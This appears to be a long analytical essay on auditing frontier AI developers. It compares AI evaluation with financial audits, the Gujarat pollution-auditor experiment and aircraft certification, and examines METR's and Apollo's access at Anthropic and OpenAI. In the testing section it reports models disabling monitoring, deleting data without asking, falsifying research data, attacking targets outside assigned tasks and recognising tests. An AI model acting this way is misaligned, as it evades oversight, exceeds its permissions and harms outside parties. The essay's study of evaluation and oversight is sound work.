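The August report made a more important claim, about whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic treats a doubling, compared with the pace before AI began speeding up the work, as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold, but was less confident about that than before. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

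METR published its findings on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A difference of 1.5 percent would be immaterial in most accounts, but this one is more like a small error that keeps a company just inside a loan limit, because Anthropic had attached a warning to the number 2. Outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to 2 without the private version.

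The measurement is much less exact than the figure of 1.97 makes it look. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate estimate published the same day, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, while other ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

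Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and thought the company apparently had. Her view is more definite than the one in METR's review, but she was writing about the situation in November and the review was about July.

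METR had unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. This looks like AAL-2 in time and access to documents. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and an AAL-2 auditor would also reproduce some of the company's own tests.

Readers of the assessment could see much less. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help competitors. METR could tell readers where the removals affected its findings, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Investors never see an accountant's working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors can read them, and no public body has the same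 power over METR's papers.

Another part of the August report received a much lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Someone told only that METR reviewed the August report could easily assume that both sections received the same scrutiny.

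### The reply that finance also started without standards

Supporters of early audits can point out that finance also required audits before it had standards ready. Britain required them in 1844, when accountants had no common rules for preparing accounts. American accountants had few written rules for auditing when Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, mostly inventory and money that customers supposedly owed. The auditors had not counted the inventory or written to the customers, because their profession did not require it. Accountants made both tests standard the following year.

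The Financial Accounting Standards Board was founded only in 1973, and American auditing standards did not include the audit risk formula until 1981. If Congress had waited for either, investors would have gone without mandatory audits for decades. Accountants might also have taken longer to learn which tests they needed, since they learned some of them from failed audits.

This is a good argument against waiting for complete standards before requiring any AI audits. It is a weaker answer to the problem of measurement. Businesses had kept their books in money for centuries before the law required audits, so accountants never had to invent a unit. Financial auditors also tend to find out when they were wrong, because a company that has faked its profits usually runs out of cash. An AI auditor who wrongly declares a model safe may find out only after a disaster, or never. AI auditors would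 therefore learn more slowly, unless they often test themselves on models with deliberately planted flaws.

Auditors don't have to wait for any of this to check a company's past conduct. METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey without an agreed measure of harm.

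## Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

METR publicly reported a mistake it found in Anthropic's staff survey, although it relied on Anthropic for access. Auditors in other fields have sometimes kept quiet about much larger errors, often because the company they audited could replace them. Finance has tried to counter this pressure with independence rules, inspectors and lawsuits. AI developers have so far relied on terms they negotiate with each evaluator.

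### Enron, Wirecard and the client's money

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron from 1985 until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken on much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron hired many of its accountants from Andersen, including its chief accounting officer.

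Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 2001 they discussed whether to drop the company but kept it as a client. An email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. One of Andersen's in-house specialists had objected to some of the accounting, and in March, after Enron complained, Andersen took the specialist off Enron work. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997.

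Reformers blamed the consulting fees in particular, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Research on such fees is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that paid their auditors more for other services. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that the fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. The ban also left the audit fee in place, and Enron's audit fee of $25 million a year would have given its auditor enough reason to keep the company happy.

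Auditors can give in to this pressure without meaning to be dishonest. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of accounting. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were 30 percent more likely to approve the accounting than those who imagined working for another business that dealt with the company, though neither group stood to gain anything. Real fees might bias auditors more, but in actual audits they also have to worry about lawsuits and their reputations.

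Wirecard also influenced how far its auditor, EY, investigated. EY approved the company's accounts for about a decade and failed to notice that money was missing. The Financial Times reported that a whistleblower warned EY of possible fraud in 2016, and that a Wirecard executive cut short an investigation by EY's fraud specialists. EY then gave another clean opinion. The firm has said that an elaborate fraud deceived it.

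In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. Inspectors need independence rules too. The regulator's head lost the job for buying and selling Wirecard shares while the regulator was investigating EY's audits of the company.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the regulator. Plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves, often for less than proper measurements would cost.

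*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The rest carried on as before.

The economists changed several things at once for the plants under the new rules. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Independent engineers then visited some of the plants without warning to repeat the auditor's readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

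Under the old system, which still applied at the other plants, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors picked a convenient number and may not have measured anything.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported much more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. Their skills and characters were presumably the same at both kinds of plant, so the difference must have come from the rules.

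The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction that came mostly from the heaviest polluters. Such evidence is unusual because most studies of auditing measure the quality of the reports, not the harm that audits are supposed to prevent. Plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity, and now had accurate figures to act on. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

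A simple inequality helps to explain the result. Let *V* be the value of a client's future business and *p* the chance that an honest report will lose it. Let *L* be what the auditor would lose if someone exposed a false report, and *q* the chance of that happening. An auditor who cares only about money gains from a false report when:

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

Suppose an honest report has an even chance (*p*) of losing a client worth $1 million, and exposure would cost a lying auditor $5 million. Lying then pays if the chance of exposure (*q*) is below 10 percent. In Gujarat, random assignment of auditors brought *p* close to zero, and back-checks raised *q*. This calculation leaves out the unconscious bias that Bazerman and colleagues found, but paying auditors a fixed fee from a pool should reduce that too.

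The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. It also relied on back-checks, which work for smoke because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a similar number. Two evaluators of an AI model may disagree even if both are honest. Still, the finding about payment and choice probably applies at least as strongly to AI auditors, since an auditor has more room to please a client when nobody can easily prove the auditor wrong.

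### Inspecting the auditors

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now make the choice rather than the managers. The main change was that the Act introduced outside inspection of audit firms. Until then the big American firms had reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed.

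Congress replaced this system with the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. It registers every firm that audits a listed company in the United States, writes the auditing standards and can fine firms or bar them from auditing these companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms it inspects cannot threaten to withdraw its funding. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million over widespread cheating in training exams.

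The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the auditors' working papers, question the team and give the firm a chance to respond. The public report describes the failures without naming the clients. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives the firm a reason to act quickly but leaves investors less informed.

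Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. The rate across all audits is lower, because inspectors look for risky ones. Even so, the largest firms' rate is surprisingly high after two decades of inspections.

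Inspection works best when firms cannot predict which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information had come from a PCAOB employee whom KPMG hired.

Several studies suggest that inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare inspected and uninspected auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a client might fail. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after inspections of its auditor began, so investors apparently trusted the figures more. Inspections started at different times for different firms,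 which makes it less likely that another reform explains the change.

The PCAOB has strong powers, but its members have little job security. A small accounting firm and a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund, challenged it in court, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that its members had too much protection from dismissal. The court left the rest of the organisation intact, but the SEC can now remove board members whenever it likes. New SEC chairs pushed out the head of the PCAOB in both 2021 and 2025.

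In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The provision failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. That year the PCAOB also withdrew rules that would have made audit firms disclose more about themselves, and postponed a new standard on quality control. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9 percent and its board members' pay by more than 40 percent. The PCAOB keeps its legal powers, but a government that wants lighter oversight can weaken it a great deal without changing the law.

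### Suing the auditor

Lawsuits increase an auditor's potential losses from a false opinion. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can sue the auditor if the accounts contain a material misstatement, and the auditor has to prove that it investigated properly. For shares that already trade, investors usually have to show that the auditor meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless. Courts have been wary of imposing broader liability on auditors. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

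It is unclear how much the threat of liability improves audits. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) found better audits, and higher fees, for companies selling shares to the public for the first time, where auditors face a stricter liability rule. Lennox and Li (2012) found no decline in quality when British audit firms changed their legal form to protect their partners' personal wealth. When EY audited Wirecard, German law limited a negligent auditor's liability to €4 million for a listed company. Parliament later raised the limit to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence, evidently because it thought the old limit was too low to discipline a firm of EY's size.

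The penalty can also be too severe to use. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm, which had 28,000 employees in the United States, stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Four firms now audit nearly all large companies, and prosecutors know that destroying one of them would leave many clients unable to find another auditor.

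Both problems would be worse in AI. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so losing one would matter more. A small nonprofit also could not pay for a disaster it had failed to foresee. Once the possible damages exceed everything it owns, larger damages would not deter it further. Insurance could increase the amount available, but an insurer would need some idea of how often AI evaluators are wrong.

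### The terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The terms AI developers offered outsiders were poor at the start of 2026 and improved during the year. When METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report.

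In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work, and linked this to the promise of outside auditors in the White House accord. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

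According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. If no outside party reviews those decisions, a company could interpret a category broadly enough to hide an embarrassing finding.

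OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

The detailed terms are narrower than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff, who will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. They may examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but may not publish any results about it. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased model can still misbehave inside the company.

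Transluce did get some protections. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can tell the public what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. These terms make it hard for the company to hide a bad result from the board, but the public still depends on the board to act on it.

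Apollo Research has a broader task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

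| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Two versions of one model, with its reasoning | Anything, since OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information; all results on internal models |
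| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six staff for four months; selected models and training records | Confidential information; staff remarks that nobody confirms |

METR's new work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly write for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If Goodfire is working mainly to help OpenAI fix its models, it is closer to a consultant than to a third-party auditor, even if the work is useful.

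Some researchers think the restrictions will stop assessors from finding problems they have not been told to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would discourage many whistleblowers, and tips uncover far more corporate fraud than outside audits do. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

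### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

An outside evaluator may be unable to publish much of what it finds. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could publish its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative.

Readers can still see much of the analysis of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. These are more directly relevant than test scores to whether the acceleration will continue. METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, included forecasts of a future model's results.

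The missing material would help with a disagreement that the public evidence cannot settle. When METR included models from every developer in its benchmark analysis, it got a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. An outsider who thinks that figure is too high cannot check it.

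Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a government inspector who is bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company, which might work once but would be a clumsy way to check a report every few months.

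According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also narrowed the work before METR had reached any conclusion, by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Readers know about this only because METR told them. An auditor's right to report what a company refused to show may be as valuable as access, since readers can see redactions in a report but would not otherwise know that a planned test was never run.

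Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The November assessment examined how fast a company was improving its models, which is information competitors would value highly. If that explains why redactions mattered more in November, the public will learn the least about safety questions whose answers are also commercially valuable.

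### Whether the evaluators are too close

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) notes that METR itself admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to a charitable funder whose main backers invest in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

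METR's published findings are the best evidence against this charge. In its reviews, METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report and doubted the August report's claim about the warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published either criticism. But captured auditors usually still object to some things. They may choose gentler questions or settle a disagreement in private, and published reports would not reveal that.

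One of the November assessment's authors had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An accounting firm would normally take the person off the audit until the talks were over. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This corresponds to *p* in the inequality above, with access in place of fees.

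The case for accepting these risks is that evaluators outside the company miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model may also do damage inside the company before release, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo benefits from demand for embedded evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

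In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was writing for herself, argues that people are talking of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standard claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. When evaluators rely on private judgement, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or turn their methods into standards. Deep access therefore has a drawback if it makes people content with conclusions they cannot check.

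Anthropic compares METR to resident bank examiners. In the United States, these examiners work for the government and have a legal right to a bank's records. The bank must pay fees to fund them but cannot choose or remove them. METR has none of these powers or protections, though it can publish more freely, since bank examiners must keep most of their findings confidential.

Examiners can get too close to a bank even when they have legal authority over it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to review how it supervised banks. Beim found that its staff were too deferential, and one person told him that examiners began to identify with a bank within weeks of arriving. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) nevertheless found that banks receiving more attention from supervisors took fewer risks without growing more slowly or earning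 less. Close supervision seems worthwhile despite some capture, at least when the supervisor has legal powers. Rotating staff regularly would probably help.

### Pooled funding, accreditation, inspectors and safe harbours

Brundage and colleagues recommend several ways to make AI auditors less dependent on developers. These include compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

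Paying auditors from a central pool is the method with the best evidence, which comes from Gujarat. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid for two $1 million audits a year, the pool would need $12 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size. A compulsory levy, like the fee that supports the PCAOB, would stop a developer from withdrawing its share after a bad report. It could also replace the donations METR now relies on, some of which come from people with a financial stake in AI.

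Assigning the auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had many engineers who could measure smoke, but only a few teams can assess a frontier model, and a developer could reasonably object to sharing its secrets with a team that lacked good security. An independent body could instead choose from a short list of qualified teams and move them between companies every few years. Preventing developers from choosing their own auditors matters more than making the assignment strictly random. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

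Accreditation would do more to make auditors competent than to make them independent of their clients. Andersen's accountants, for example, were fully qualified. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialities, and California has passed a law creating a public register of AI auditors. Strict entry rules could also worsen the shortage of evaluators, giving developers fewer auditors to choose from without making those auditors freer to criticise them. Accreditation would do more for independence if auditors could lose it for going easy on a client.

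That requires someone to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Its inspectors could read evidence a developer redacted and tell the public whether it supported the auditor's conclusion, without revealing the evidence itself. They could also test auditors by giving them models with planted flaws, a version of Gujarat's back-checks. The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest that such a body should have independent funding and some protection against a hostile government, although the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling limits how much protection Congress can give the body's members.

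Safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test systems in good faith, would mainly help people whom no developer has hired. They would also make an embedded assessor slightly more independent, because one who lost access could keep testing the public versions of a model without fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice, so that it does not excuse careless work. A very broad safe harbour would remove the threat of liability that deters auditors from giving false opinions.

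An inspector with access to unredacted evidence seems the most urgent of these, since developers already have evaluators in their offices and the public cannot judge what the redactions hide. A payment pool could follow fairly easily once a public body exists to run it. Until then, the most useful protection is probably an evaluator's right to say what it asked for and did not get. Transluce and Apollo both secured that right from OpenAI without a law requiring it.

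## Approving a product before use

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise a model but cannot stop its release. An aviation regulator can keep a new airliner out of passenger service until the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the rules. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need a way to establish that a model is safe enough before people use it. Aircraft engineers have known for decades that tests alone cannot show that a design is safe enough from the worst failures. Testing AI is harder still because some AI models recognise when they are being tested.

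### From application to certificate

In the United States, type certification begins when a manufacturer applies to the FAA. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. For a large airliner, these are mainly the airworthiness standards in force on the date of the application, so the manufacturer knows most of the requirements while it is still designing the aircraft. If a design has features the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787.

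Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and grade the effect. A broken reading light has no effect on safety, while a failure that would prevent a safe landing is catastrophic. The grade determines how unlikely the failure has to be and how much evidence the FAA will want.

Next, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a means of compliance for each rule, which may be a calculation, an inspection, a ground test or a flight test. In one ground test, the wing must hold one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The Airbus A380's wing broke just short of that in 2006, and Airbus had to strengthen it. The following month, in an evacuation test with a 90-second limit, 873 people got out of an A380 in 78 seconds, in the dark and with half the exits blocked.

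The manufacturer's pilots fly the aircraft first, and FAA pilots later repeat selected tests. An aircraft with a new type of turbine engine must also fly at least 300 hours to show it is reliable. If the FAA finds that the design complies, it must by law issue the certificate. The FAA delegates many of these findings to the manufacturer's own staff. Later changes to the design need further approval. The 787 took about eight years from application to certificate.

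AI developers have no approval process as complete as aviation's. In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed that developers borrow aerospace's method of systematically listing possible failures. They knew of no earlier use of the method to examine ethical risks in AI products. Tracing a design back to its requirements is also harder for AI, because researchers struggle to interpret a model's weights.

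### Where one in a billion comes from

Under the FAA's rules, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". Official guidance interprets this as an average probability of about one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per hour of flight. Regulators arrived at the figure by working backwards from the accident record of earlier airliners. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so system failures could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

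10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Only the first two numbers came from evidence. European guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. A modern airliner could well have more than 100 ways to fail. If so, meeting the target for each one would allow more accidents than the regulators intended.

Engineers can rarely make a single part this reliable, so they add backups. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems that fail independently, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. The chance is higher if a single event can disable all three. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died.

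The estimates can also be badly wrong. Boeing calculated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been at most about 1 in 20,000. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

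### Why testing cannot prove it

Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* per hour, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. That rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a billion per hour. One copy of the system running day and night would take more than 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 34 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

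*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines ways around this and finds none that work. Extrapolating from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs also takes far too much testing to reach such low rates. Another method is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. That helps only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence at this level would again take too long. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. An AI developer that relies on several safeguards should worry that they will fail together too, especially if it trained them on similar data.

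Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found a similar limit with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who has no strong prior opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Evidence of careful development can add some confidence, but they did not think it could make up the enormous difference between the reliability engineers can show by testing and the reliability regulators ask for.

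Airliners depend on software, which regulators accept largely because of how the manufacturer developed it. DO-178C, a standard that the aviation body RTCA published in 2011, assigns software a level according to the worst failure it could contribute to, and sets more objectives for higher levels.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
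|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | No strict limit | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

At level A, programmers must be able to trace the code to requirements, and someone other than the author must check much of the work. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard does not assign software a failure rate at any level, so the regulator approves software based on how carefully it was developed and tested.

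No experiment has shown that level A software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. The best evidence is its record, which is very good but not perfect. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbed sharply after leaving Perth because a software error let a flight computer use data from a sensor that had failed four years earlier. The crew landed safely.

This approach works poorly for an AI model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from code written to meet a requirement. It would work better for the ordinary software around the model, such as a program that logs what an AI agent does or shuts it down.

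### Ten thousand clean tests of an AI model

If a developer sends a model 10,000 test requests and sees no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a larger test. The company gave the new model 54,218 coding tasks from its internal records and had an automated monitor grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Thirty-four tasks got a 3, which covers actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. None got a 4, the grade for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of grade 4 behaviour could still be about 55 per million tasks, even if the monitor never missed a case.

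Small tests also become less useful as models improve. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. At Astra's rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84 percent chance of finding no falsification.

This arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use. In one test, OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target 55.4 percent of the time at its maximum reasoning setting, and Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated a different hacking exercise, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500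 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a clean result in its tests does not establish that the model will behave well elsewhere.

A regulator could try to set a target for AI the way aviation did. Suppose people would tolerate one catastrophe a century from a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day. The limit would then be about one catastrophe in 90 trillion messages. The limit on bad answers could be looser, because a bad answer would hardly ever cause a catastrophe unless somebody acted on it and other defences failed. But nobody knows how many bad answers there would be for each catastrophe, and AI has no long accident record to estimate this from.

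Tests are better at showing what a model can do than at proving that its safeguards will hold. One successful attack on a well-protected system proves that the model can carry out such an attack. Approval before release therefore seems more practical as a check for dangerous abilities than as a check on safeguards, although testers can still miss an ability that the model hides.

### Models that recognise tests

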